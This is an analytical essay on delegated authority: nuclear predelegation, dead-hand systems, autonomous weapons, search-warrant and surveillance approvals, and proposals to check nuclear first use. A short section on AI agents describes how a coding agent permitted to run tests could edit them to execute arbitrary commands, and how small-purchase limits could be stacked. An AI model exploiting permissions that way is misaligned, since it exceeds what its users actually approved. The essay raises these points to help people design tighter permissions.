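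The instruction has four parts. Its *scope* is what it permits, here payments of up to $500 to one stationer. Its *trigger* is the event that causes a payment, here a matching invoice. It also specifies who may act, here the accounting software, and when the permission expires.

The rule fails when a case fits its wording but isn't what the manager had in mind. Suppose a dishonest employee orders $499 of toner every day and sells it. Every invoice is genuine and matches a purchase order, so the software pays. The manager would probably have questioned the fifth invoice, but no longer sees them.

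Armed forces call authority of this kind *predelegation*. American presidents used it for nuclear weapons for more than thirty years.

### Eisenhower's instructions

In February 1956 President Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack wouldn't use every weapon he had. Knight-Boyle explains that the United States then had almost no early warning and no efficient way to get a president's order to its forces. A commander who asked for permission might still have been waiting when the bombs fell. That April, Eisenhower authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory.

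Eisenhower signed a much broader authorisation in May 1957, and officials spent more than two years turning it into instructions. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), an early draft available on the website The President and the Bomb, limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

Eisenhower was particularly concerned about how far down the chain of command the authority might go. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, he did not want a commander such as the head of an American army in Europe to have it without his specific approval. At a meeting in June 1958, he said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out" (Burr, 2001). Only six or seven top commanders were to read the instructions, and each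 would have to certify that he had not shown them to anyone.

The version for the head of Strategic Air Command, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, is still partly secret, but the released text covers all four parts:

- **Scope:** defending the United States and its forces, and retaliating against "the enemy identified as responsible" for a nuclear attack on the country.
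- **Trigger:** for defence, an attack so urgent that there was clearly no time for the president to decide. For retaliation, a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States and a complete loss of contact with the president.
- **Who may act:** certain senior commanders.
- **Expiry:** as soon as the commander could communicate with the president or a successor.

The Atlantic commander also had to warn the crews of manned forces that he might recall them before they reached their targets, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. The option of recall left some chance to correct a mistake, which a missile would not have allowed.

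The trigger was the weakest part because, for forces abroad, it did not separate nuclear attacks from conventional ones. Burr lists the kinds of attack that counted, such as missiles from a submarine or a major assault on an area that large American forces occupied. The list ruled out a nuclear reply to a border skirmish. But if Soviet-bloc troops had overrun the Americans in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without asking permission.

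The commander also had to decide whether there was time to call Washington. Eisenhower had approved a class of cases, but a commander under attack would judge whether a particular case belonged to it. The instructions sensibly told commanders not to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", but this did little to prevent such mistakes.

Within days of taking office, President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a commander who was out of touch with the president during a major Soviet military move might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Bundy gave the warning in a memo of 30 January 1961, which Knight-Boyle quotes, but Kennedy left the instructions in place.

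### Furtherance

By March 1964 the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. President Johnson approved an updated version that month, on the understanding that it was basically the same as Eisenhower's.

Four years later, the orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and no matter which of the two countries was responsible, according to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012).

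That is hard to reconcile with the 1959 wording, which aimed retaliation at the enemy responsible, probably because the commanders' authority was narrower than the attack they had ready. The 1960 war plan treated the whole Soviet bloc, including China, as one set of targets. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected that it was unfair to include China if it had done nothing. A later version let the president withhold the attack on any one country. But Furtherance applied when the president was dead or missing, and its 1964 instructions apparently did not tell commanders to spare China.

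On 14 October 1968, Johnson's advisers asked him to change the orders. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), Clark Clifford, the secretary of defense, proposed that commanders respond against one country rather than both, be allowed a limited response to a small or accidental attack, and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. They would also receive two documents instead of one, the second summarizing nuclear agreements with other countries. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the change essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the revision the next day.

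Burr asks why nobody had done this earlier, especially Robert McNamara, who had argued for more flexible nuclear plans during his seven years as secretary of defense. One possible reason is that nothing required them to. A commander's authority ended once he could reach the president, but the released text sets no date for the instructions themselves to expire, so a bad judgment could remain in force until somebody thought to reconsider it.

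### Taking the authority back

The last formal delegation covered air defence. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) reports that from 1965 the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, could use nuclear weapons under severe restrictions. He had to try repeatedly to contact civilian leaders first, and he could use only low-yield defensive weapons over American or Canadian territory and waters. This authority ended in 1992.

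It is less certain whether that ended all predelegation. In 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* quoted unnamed sources who said some elements still existed, while the White House would not comment. Burr wrote in 2012 that the answer was still not public. Submarine crews kept the technical ability to launch on their own until 1997, though this did not imply permission to do so.

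General Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually concluded that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better equipment had reduced the benefits. Early warning let the president hear about an attack before it landed. Backup command posts and separate emergency communications made it more likely that an order would get through afterwards. Forces also became much faster at acting on an order, so they had less need of one in advance. In the late 1940s Strategic Air Command expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war, and by 1957 it was aiming for two hours.

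The choice comes down to comparing two expected losses. Let *u* be the chance that an attack calls for a response and nobody with authority is reachable, and let *I* be the loss from inaction. Let *w* be the chance that the standing authority leads to a wrong use, and *W* the loss from that. Delegating does less harm than waiting if

*u* × *I* > *w* × *W*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that failing to respond to an attack causes 100 units of harm and a wrong use of the weapons causes 1,000. Over ten years, the standing authority has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a wrong use, so its expected harm is 0.2 units. With poor communications, the chance of an attack when nobody can be reached is 1 in 100 over the same period. Refusing to delegate then has an expected harm of 1 unit, so delegation is clearly better. Better radios and command posts cut that chance to 1 in 1,000, which lowers the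 expected harm of refusing to 0.1 units. Delegation is now the more dangerous choice, even though the commanders and weapons are the same. The two choices have equal expected harm when the chance of an attack with nobody reachable is 1 in 500.

The loss from inaction is particularly hard to estimate. Shooting down a bomber may save a city. Retaliating after the city is gone might destroy some weapons the enemy has not yet fired, but otherwise its value lies mostly in deterring the attack beforehand, and a secret order deters only an enemy who suspects it exists. The case for delegating was therefore much better for air defence than for retaliation. Using small weapons over home territory would also have been less likely to start a wider war, which may be why the air defence delegation lasted longest.

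### When the holder is dead

Governments have several ways to prepare for a leader who dies or can't be reached. These methods differ in how much they leave for a living person to decide.

#### Succession

The United States relies publicly on a line of succession. If the president dies, the law gives the office to the vice president, then the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet. Since 1980 one of these people has stayed away from events that bring all the others together. The new president then judges the attack that has actually happened.

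This works only if the military knows who the successor is. At a meeting on Furtherance in March 1964, an aide said that if there was no vice president, "the power is in McNamara's hands". The office had been vacant since Johnson succeeded Kennedy four months earlier. But by law the speaker of the House came next, ahead of McNamara, the secretary of defense. If Johnson had died in an attack, the officers might have followed McNamara's orders instead of the speaker's.

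Britain has no constitutional line of succession, but the prime minister may secretly appoint up to three ministers as nuclear deputies, in a fixed order. Lewis and Tertrais found no known procedure for China and expected the sudden loss of its leader to set off a succession crisis.

#### Letters of last resort

Britain also prepares for the loss of the prime minister and every deputy. Since 1972 each prime minister has written four *letters of last resort*, one for the commander of each missile submarine. Past prime ministers' options included retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the commander, and putting the submarine under allied command.

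Unlike Furtherance, a letter can forbid retaliation in advance as well as authorise it. Each prime minister also makes this choice personally, so a new one can't inherit the previous decision by doing nothing. But the prime minister has to choose without knowing who attacked, why, or what is left of Britain. A letter can avoid that problem by leaving the choice to the commander, who then holds the authority to decide.

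No code from outside the submarine enforces the letter's orders. British officials have said that submarines don't need locks like those on American weapons because launching takes so many people acting together. A crew ordered not to retaliate would therefore be restrained by discipline and by the need to get everyone required for a launch to disobey at once.

#### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which Russia inherited. According to Lewis and Tertrais, it works only if the Kremlin or the General Staff has activated it, nuclear weapons have exploded on Russian territory, and all contact with political and military leaders has been lost. Officers can then send the launch order by firing rockets that carry communications equipment. The United States had a comparable rocket system until 1991.

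Lewis and Tertrais and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) both describe Perimeter as passing authority to a lower-level official, which leaves the last decision to a person. Many people call the system the "Dead Hand" and imagine that it launches by itself. Schwartz and Horowitz also use both names for the same system, but Lewis and Tertrais use "Dead Hand" for a separate, fully automatic design from the 1980s that the Soviet Union never put into service. Both accounts rest on books and journalism rather than published Russian orders, so the details are less certain than those of the American instructions.

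On this account, Perimeter is closer to Eisenhower's instructions than its reputation suggests. Both pass authority downward after an attack and a loss of contact. Perimeter also needs someone to switch it on, so the leaders make a judgment closer to the time of the attack. But the officers who receive the authority may know little more than that the conditions have been met.

### Threats that carry themselves out

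Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation, but Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a government could use automation to coerce an opponent in a crisis. Suppose Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear strikes on any NATO country that helps Estonia. NATO might doubt the threat, because carrying it out could bring nuclear retaliation on Russia. If Russia has handed the decision to a computer, its leaders can no longer back down, so the threat is easier to believe.

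Schwartz and Horowitz tested automated nuclear threats in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. Respondents found automated threats more credible than ordinary ones and were more willing to back down when faced with them. Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems incredibly dangerous, but warn that governments may be tempted to build them. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter a nuclear attack.

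An automated threat would probably not work so well in practice. Russia would have to convince NATO that the system was real and that nobody could switch it off. A sensible government would want a hidden switch, and it could not easily prove that it had none. People in a survey can accept the researchers' description of the system, but NATO would hear it from an opponent with a strong reason to bluff.

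The trigger would also be far harder to define than Perimeter's. Sensors can detect a nuclear explosion, but a computer would have to decide what counts as coming to Estonia's aid. It might be a division of troops, a shipment of ammunition or a surveillance aircraft that strays over the border. A narrow definition would let NATO help in ways the computer ignored, while a broad one could start a nuclear war over a stray aircraft. The threat is believable because nobody can call it off, but that also prevents anyone from correcting such a mistake.

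### Switching on an autonomous weapon

A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon also judges a class of cases in advance. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The directive defines such a weapon as one that, "once activated", can select and engage targets without further human intervention, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The scope is the kind of target and the area, the trigger is a sensor reading that matches that kind of target, and the permission expires when the weapon runs out of time, fuel or ammunition.

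The directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" can therefore cover very different decisions. Suppose a ship's captain turns on a system that shoots down incoming missiles for the next ten minutes. Hardly anything else flies at a ship that fast, so the captain has a good idea of what the system will hit. Now suppose a commander sends drones to attack military trucks anywhere in a city over six hours. By the fourth hour, refugees may be driving some of those trucks. Both the captain and the commander made a judgment in advance, but the commander could predict much less about what the drones would hit.

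The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires anyone who authorises the use of such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. This makes that person answerable for the choice of class, but it does not set a maximum area or number of hours.

The Pentagon last revised the directive in 2023, and President Trump ordered another update by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 text applies until it is replaced. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase, as the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon shows.

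The Senate's version of this year's defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not explain what that judgment would involve. Horowitz, who worked on the directive's last revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that Congress could usefully write the central role of humans into law. Limiting how long and how widely a weapon may search after activation would do more than repeating the phrase about human judgment.

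Policy can also be the only thing keeping a person involved. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously but are semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". A commander could then grant much broader permission in advance by changing a rule, without altering the weapon.

### Standing permissions for AI agents

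People who use AI agents give advance permission whenever they tell an agent to stop asking about some kind of action. Their reason is usually different from Eisenhower's. The user is easy to reach but doesn't want to answer the same question two hundred times a day. Answering each time takes up the user's time, and someone interrupted so often may stop reading the questions.

That is a good reason to pre-approve frequent, low-stakes, reversible actions, such as reading a project's files. It doesn't justify pre-approving the deletion of a database, because the agent will rarely need to do that and answering one more question takes almost no effort.

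People can easily misjudge how much these permissions allow. Suppose a programmer lets a coding agent run a project's tests without asking, thinking this is one harmless action. Tests are programs, and if the agent can also edit them, it can put any command into a test and run it under the same permission. Unless something else confines the tests, the permission covers whatever the agent can write.

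Limits on single actions have a similar gap. An agent allowed to make purchases under $50 can spend almost $5,000 over a hundred purchases, so the permission also needs a limit on total spending. The permission should expire when the task ends.

### When the holder still decides

Advance judgment fails the test of silence when applied to a single action. Once the finance manager has signed the stationery instruction, a payment can go out even if the manager does nothing. The manager's judgment can still stand above execution for the whole class of payments, because the software could not make them until the manager agreed to the instruction, and it has to stop if the manager withdraws it.

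For that to be true, the gate has to check that the instruction is still in force and that the payment is within its limits, and the software must have no other way to pay. The software must also be able to establish the trigger without remaking the manager's decision, as when it checks whether an invoice matches a purchase order. Eisenhower's instructions, however, gave much of the judgment to the commander, who had to decide whether an attack left "no time" to call the president.

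Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet in the cases where predelegation seems most useful. A president who has lost contact with a commander can't withdraw the commander's authority, and a prime minister who has died can't revise a letter of instructions. The best either can do is keep the class narrow and review it beforehand.

A renewal date helps because the permission then expires unless whoever has the authority to grant it renews it. If Eisenhower's instructions had lapsed when he left office, Kennedy would have had to read Bundy's warning and decide whether to renew them.

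## Separation of powers between proposing, approving and executing

The US Constitution bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time, so a president who wants to keep one must regularly return to Congress, whose members don't answer to the president and have their own reasons to refuse. A renewal date on Eisenhower's nuclear instructions would have been a weaker check, because it would only have sent them to the next president.

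Dividing proposal, approval and execution is a small part of the *separation of powers*, the practice of dividing government among bodies that don't control one another. The French judge and writer Montesquieu gave the best-known account of it in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He distinguished making laws, carrying them out, and judging crimes and disputes. A ruler who both makes and enforces the laws can pass tyrannical ones so as to enforce them tyrannically, and a judge who also commands the police can oppress whomever he likes. Montesquieu also distinguished the power to order something from the power to prevent it. An approver needs only the power to prevent. A judge who refuses a search warrant stops that search, but can't send the police to a different house.

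When Americans debated their new constitution, critics complained that it mixed the branches' powers, since the president could veto laws and the Senate had to confirm appointments. James Madison answered them in three *Federalist* essays in 1788. In number 47 he argued that Montesquieu objected only to the same hands holding the whole power of two branches, not to one branch having some say in another's acts. In number 48 he called written boundaries "parchment barriers", which an ambitious legislature would gradually overstep. In number 51 he proposed giving each branch the "necessary constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the others.

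Madison was defending *checks and balances*, which give each body a limited part in the others' work, usually a power to block it. Under *strict separation*, each body does its own job and leaves the others alone. Judges would try burglars, and the police would decide on their own which houses to search. So strict separation can't provide a gate, because a body that stays out of another's work can't stop it. But a check still needs some separation, since a judge whom the police chief could dismiss would be unlikely to refuse the chief often.

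A two-person rule, by contrast, divides one power between people in the same hierarchy. Two missile officers can stop each other from launching alone, but they have the same commander and depend on the same superiors for promotion. Separation of duties inside a company has a similar limit, because a chief executive who can dismiss every clerk can push a forged invoice past all of them. Adding more clerks doesn't remove this weakness, because they would all have the same boss.

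### Four roles and four questions

The design has four roles. A *proposer* asks for an action, an *approver* decides whether it may happen, an *executor* carries it out, and a *reviewer* examines it afterwards. For a search warrant, these are usually a detective, a judge, police officers, and the trial judge, who can exclude illegally obtained evidence.

The detective who applies for a warrant often takes part in the search, which does little harm because neither role includes the power to authorize it. Combining either role with the approver's is much worse. In 1971 the Supreme Court rejected a warrant in a New Hampshire murder case because the state's attorney general, who was leading the investigation, had issued it as a justice of the peace. In 1979 it rejected a New York search in which a town justice had joined the police in an adult bookshop and decided on the spot what they could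 seize.

Even when different people propose, approve and execute decisions, one of them may control another. To detect this, it helps to ask who appoints the approver, who pays, who supplies the information, and who can remove the approver from office.

A government that controls appointments can choose people who will agree with it. Madison thought permanent tenure would soon destroy judges' sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. A short, renewable term preserves that dependence, because the approver will need the appointer again in a few years to be reappointed.

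Pay can bias an approver even when nobody orders them to approve. Georgia used to pay some justices of the peace, who were not employed by the police, $5 for each search warrant they issued and nothing for each one they refused. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1977 that this violated the Constitution.

An approver who is honest, well paid and impossible to dismiss can reason well and still make the wrong decision if the proposer writes the only account of the facts and leaves out a crucial one. The approver's dependence on the proposer for information is the hardest kind to remove, because the proposer has usually done the investigating.

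The power to remove an approver is the bluntest form of control over approval, since whoever can replace an approver can often turn a refusal into an approval. Letting the proposer choose among approvers has a similar effect. For example, an employee whose payment is refused by one manager can take it to another.

The same questions apply to the other roles. Executors are unlikely to refuse an action that the approver has blocked if the proposer can dismiss them. A reviewer whose funding depends on the approver has a reason to judge the approver leniently.

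### Search warrants

To get a search warrant, an American police officer swears to a written statement called an affidavit. It has to show *probable cause*, roughly a good reason to expect evidence of a crime in a particular place. In 1948 Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a judge should decide whether it does, because police officers are engaged in the "often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime".

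Judges are fairly independent of the police by three of the four tests, since the police don't appoint, pay or remove them. But officers supply nearly everything a judge reads, and the suspect isn't there to contradict it.

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) is the largest study of how judges use this independence. It covers more than 33,000 applications that officers filed over three years through Utah's electronic warrant system, including the full text of the affidavits and timestamps for the judges' reviews. Judges approved more than 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and in one case in ten the judge opened, reviewed and approved the warrant within 60 seconds.

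Warrant review was fast even before electronic filing. In a 1985 study cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, the median time for 84 observed warrant proceedings was two minutes and twelve seconds.

#### What a 98% approval rate proves

Suppose detectives in one county want to carry out 1,000 searches a year and have weak grounds for 200 of them. The local judge reads carefully and refuses nine weak applications in ten. The detectives learn this, so they bring only 20 of the weak ones. The judge sees 820 applications, refuses 18 and approves 97.8%. In the next county, the judge refuses 2% of applications at random without reading them. The detectives there bring all 1,000, and 98% are approved. The approval rates are almost identical, but the careful judge has approved 2 weak applications and the careless judge 196.

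A high approval rate could therefore result from excellent review or from no review at all. The refusals are also ambiguous, since about five in every hundred applications failed at first and succeeded later, perhaps because officers added missing facts or found a more willing judge.

The reading times are better evidence, because they measure what judges did rather than what detectives chose to bring. At about 240 words a minute, a judge can read around 700 words in three minutes. Some applications are short and routine, but even after accounting for length and complexity, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had probably not read many approved warrants carefully or in full. They also found clear failures of review in a random sample of warrants. This is good evidence that some approvals were false, though it doesn't establish what share of the 98% were.

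The Utah judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the article had inaccuracies and problems with its methods. The data also come from a single state. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal where law professors discuss new scholarship, thought other states probably have similar shortcomings.

At least one well-known case outside Utah fits the pattern. In March 2020 police in Louisville, Kentucky, broke down the door of Breonna Taylor, who was not a suspect in their investigation, and shot her dead. They had a no-knock warrant, which allows officers to enter without announcing themselves. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite reports that the judge signed five such warrants in twelve minutes.

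Later investigations found that officers had lied under oath in the application, which the judge could hardly have detected by reading it. But the affidavit also contained little or no evidence that the people in the apartment were dangerous or likely to destroy evidence, and a no-knock warrant requires one or the other. A judge who read the affidavit with that requirement in mind could have refused the warrant.

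Judges have the means to resist the police, but less of the motive that Madison also thought necessary. A judge who refuses a warrant has to face an annoyed officer and may be blamed if the suspect commits another crime, while one who approves a bad warrant often hears nothing more about it. Since 1984 the Supreme Court has also let prosecutors use evidence that police found while reasonably relying on a defective warrant, so the trial judge often has no reason to undo the mistake.

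### The British double lock

Britain requires two approvals for its most intrusive surveillance powers, such as intercepting calls and hacking into phones. If MI5, the domestic security service, wants to intercept someone's calls, it applies to the home secretary, the minister responsible for policing and security. If the minister agrees, a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must review and approve the decision before anyone can issue the warrant. When a police force wants to hack a phone, its chief usually gives the first approval instead of the minister. The UK government's *Report on the Operation of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* calls this the "double lock".

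Of the two approvers, the minister decides whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, and the commissioner reviews that conclusion on the principles that courts use to review government decisions. A commissioner may therefore approve a warrant that he or she would not have issued. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the investigatory powers commissioner, who heads the system, to decide, but can't take the request to any of the other judges.

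The four questions give these answers for an MI5 warrant:

| Role | Who appoints | Who pays | Who informs | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer and executor: MI5 | The home secretary appoints its head | Parliament | Its own officers | The home secretary |
| First approver: home secretary | The prime minister | Parliament | MI5 and Home Office officials | The prime minister |
| Second approver: judicial commissioner | The prime minister, on senior judges' recommendation | The Treasury sets the pay, and the home secretary funds the office | MI5 and the Home Office, through the application | Both houses of Parliament, or the prime minister in a few cases such as bankruptcy |
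| Reviewer: a special tribunal that hears complaints | The king, on ministers' advice | The Home Office | Complainants and MI5 | The king, if Parliament asks |

The commissioners are well protected against removal. Their renewable three-year terms are a weakness, though many of them are retired judges with no career left to protect. In spring 2025, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO, 2025) announced three reappointments, each for another three years.

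Money is a bigger problem, because the home secretary signs many of the warrants that commissioners review and also decides how much their office can spend. For 2025/26 the office received £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Applications for one common type of data had risen by 9% in a year. The office warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections and slower approvals. A future minister could also cut the budget to punish a refusal, though nothing suggests that this cut was made for that reason.

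Information is the other weak point. IPCO reported that when the double lock began in 2018, the commissioners' training relied on briefings from a dedicated team that the intelligence agencies had provided. Probably no one else could have explained how the powers worked, but the commissioners were learning from the people whose applications they would judge. In 2023 the foreign secretary, who signs warrants for Britain's other two intelligence agencies, refused to let the commissioner see certain documents. No public authority had done this before. The commissioner challenged the refusal, and the government released the documents in September 2024.

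An agency can also be wrong about its own conduct. MI5 told courts that it had neither confirmed nor denied whether a man known as Agent X worked for it, although one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that he did. The commissioner's office investigated and gave the prime minister its full report in July 2026, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*. The courts had failed to detect the false account, even though they can test evidence in ways that a commissioner reading a warrant application usually can't.

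Honest mistakes have the same effect. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) describes an example from the commissioner's report for 2025, published on 29 October 2026. The commissioner found that GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications, had wrongly linked members of the public to terrorism because an unusual internet application misled its analysts. On five occasions, officers stopped people at ports or airports, detained them and copied their devices. The commissioner accepted that GCHQ could not have foreseen the fault. A judge who read the same intelligence would probably have believed it too.

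#### Thirteen refusals

In 2024 judicial commissioners refused 13 applications out of about 7,200 that they had the power to refuse, or roughly one in 550.

| Type of application | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking of particular devices | 3,036 | 8 |
| Interception of particular people's communications | 3,059 | 1 |
| Keeping material covered by lawyer–client confidentiality | 144 | 3 |
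| Holding a class of large personal datasets | 90 | 1 |
| All other types | about 890 | 0 |

Commissioners refused about 2% of requests to keep confidential legal material but only 0.03% of interception requests. Judges may know more about legal confidentiality than about phone networks, or agencies may ask for more than they should when lawyers are involved. With three refusals, chance could also explain much of the difference.

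As in Utah, approvers do more than refuse applications. Commissioners asked for outside clarification in 93 cases in 2024, and approved most of them after the applicant supplied enough information or revised the request. Agencies also have a reason to drop weak applications early, since two people have to sign them. The commissioners have encouraged agencies to brief them well before submitting anything novel or contentious, and IPCO said in its 2018 report that this was working well. Such briefings can improve an application or lead the agency to drop it, and the count of refusals includes neither result. The briefings can also make a commissioner feel partly responsible for the plan.

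British applications for *communications data* are a clearer example of how a low rejection rate can understate the scrutiny that requests receive. This data records who contacted whom and when, but generally not what they said. No minister is involved, and trained staff at the commissioner's office decide most requests. In 2024 they made 320,539 decisions. They rejected only 65 requests, about one in 5,000, but returned 29,129, or 9%, for more work.

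### Nuclear first use

A president can both propose and approve nuclear *first use*, a nuclear strike on an enemy that hasn't used nuclear weapons. The military executes the order, and Congress can review it only afterwards. A rule modeled on the search warrant would require approval from someone the president doesn't command. The rules for retaliation could stay as they are, since most critics of the present system accept that a president may answer a nuclear attack at once.

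The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* (Singh, 2018) explains that the drafters first gave Congress the power to "make" war, then changed "make" to "declare". They also dropped the old Congress's power to direct military operations. Starting a war therefore appears to belong to Congress and fighting it to the president, but a first nuclear strike could count as either.

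The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* argues that whether the president needs Congress's authorisation for a strike depends on the circumstances. There is a strong argument that the president needs it to strike a perceived nuclear threat before an attack has begun or become imminent. The president might not need it when responding to a conventional attack or already fighting a conventional war. Former commanders see the least protection against a reckless order in one of these same situations, when a conventional war is going badly.

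#### Asking Congress

Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed making Congress the approver of any nuclear first strike. Their bill, introduced in the 2017–19 Congress and again in January 2025, would forbid such a strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Representative Scott Peters introduced another bill on the subject in May 2025.

Any such law has to define first use. The 2017 version counted only a nuclear attack as a first strike by the enemy. Singh points out that the president therefore could not have answered even a devastating biological attack with nuclear weapons until Congress agreed. A broader definition would let the president respond to more kinds of attack, but would leave more to argue about, such as whether a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals is enough, or satellite evidence that an enemy is fuelling its missiles.

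Whoever decides that the enemy has struck first also decides whether the approval requirement applies. The 2017 bill left that decision to the president, who could have made a mistake or lied. Requiring the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to confirm the attack would reduce both risks.

Another objection is that Congress would take over the president's job as commander in chief. Congress can refuse to buy a weapon, but it is much less clear that it can tell a president which of the weapons it has already bought to use in a war. Supporters of the bill reply that the Constitution also lets Congress make rules for the armed forces, and that the president commands within those rules. Courts have mostly refused to settle disputes over war powers, so a president might ignore the law and challenge Congress to respond.

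Singh worries most about deadlock. The House might authorise a strike and the Senate refuse, while an enemy watching the debate attacked first. But deadlock in Congress would mean no first strike, which is how a default-block rule should work when the approver can't decide. The bill's main drawback is that it would weaken nuclear threats. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the United States might answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones. Under the bill, an enemy could check whether Congress had authorised such a reply.

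That drawback is easy to overstate. The American government had privately ruled out using nuclear weapons in the Gulf, so the bill would have weakened a bluff. The drawback may matter more for allies who rely on American nuclear protection against an invasion. If they stopped trusting that protection, some might build their own nuclear weapons, and more leaders could then order a launch.

Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Dumbacher notes that few members have signed on to this kind of legislation and that it seems unlikely to advance, although 61% of Americans in a recent poll were uncomfortable with sole authority. The 2017 bill attracted 81 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate but never came to a vote. An earlier attempt, in 1972, lost in the Senate by 68 votes to 10. A president could also veto any bill that passed,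 and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

#### Asking the cabinet

Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, the national security experts who criticised reliance on military disobedience, suggested a smaller change in 2018. Before a first strike, the secretary of defense would have to confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal. This would be much faster than a vote in Congress and could stay secret. It would also spare military officers from deciding a disputed legal question in a few minutes. Singh, who rejects the bills in Congress, supports this proposal.

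The constitutional objection is weaker against Betts and Waxman's proposal, because the two officials would certify the order without sharing the decision. But they would have to certify a lawful order even if they considered it disastrous, so the proposal addresses only illegal strikes.

The two officials would also have little independence from the president, who appoints them with the Senate's consent and can dismiss them at any time. They would hear about the crisis from the same military staff as the president. Singh acknowledges that the rule might encourage presidents to fill these posts with loyal friends or relatives who would sign whatever they received. The Senate could refuse to confirm such people, but it would have to do so years before anyone knew about the crisis.

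A president can use dismissal to remove an investigator, as Nixon did during the Watergate scandal. On one Saturday evening in October 1973, he ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to fire Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating the scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. The next official in line, Robert Bork, then fired Cox.

Defenders of the proposal reply that a similar crisis before a nuclear strike would be worth having. Firing a cabinet member takes time, alerts other people and gives the president another chance to reconsider. Nixon got his way that evening, but the episode badly damaged his presidency. These effects would help against a hasty order, but they are less reassuring when a president is determined or doesn't expect to survive politically anyway.

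The gate would be considerably stronger if only Senate-confirmed officials could certify an order. If the president then dismissed the attorney general, the gate would stay closed until the Senate confirmed a successor, although this would revive the complaint that Congress was controlling the commander in chief. Making the vice president an approver would avoid the problem of dismissal, since the president can't fire the vice president.

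The rule's strength also depends on how the government adopts it. Betts and Waxman's proposal could take effect through an executive order, but the president could revoke that order just before ordering a launch. A law would be harder to escape. The proposal has not yet been adopted, and the president can still order first use alone.

### Emergencies and approval after the act

Waiting for approval can itself cause harm. British agencies can begin surveillance without a commissioner's approval in urgent cases, such as an immediate threat to life. A commissioner must then be told and can quash the warrant, as IPCO explains. The law allows three working days for this decision. If the commissioner refuses, the agency has to stop as soon as it can, and the commissioner can order it to destroy what it collected.

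Urgent warrants skip prior approval, so the system executes by default for a few days. In 2024 they made up 264 of the 3,058 interception warrants (9%) and 565 of the 3,028 hacking warrants (19%). The share for hacking is large enough to make the exception an important part of the system.

Later approval works fairly well for surveillance because, after a refusal, the agency stops listening and deletes its recordings, even though its officers can't forget what they heard. A later refusal can undo much less of a house search. American police can enter a home without a warrant to help an injured person, chase a fleeing suspect, or prevent someone from destroying evidence. If they had no good reason to enter, a judge may later exclude what they found, which helps a defendant at trial, but an innocent family whose door the police broke down has to sue.

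Congressional approval would be almost useless if it came after a nuclear strike. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress authorises the action. Singh observes that the resolution doesn't restrict which weapons the president may use in the meantime. A nuclear strike could be over in under an hour, so Congress would be left to debate how to respond to the enemy's retaliation.

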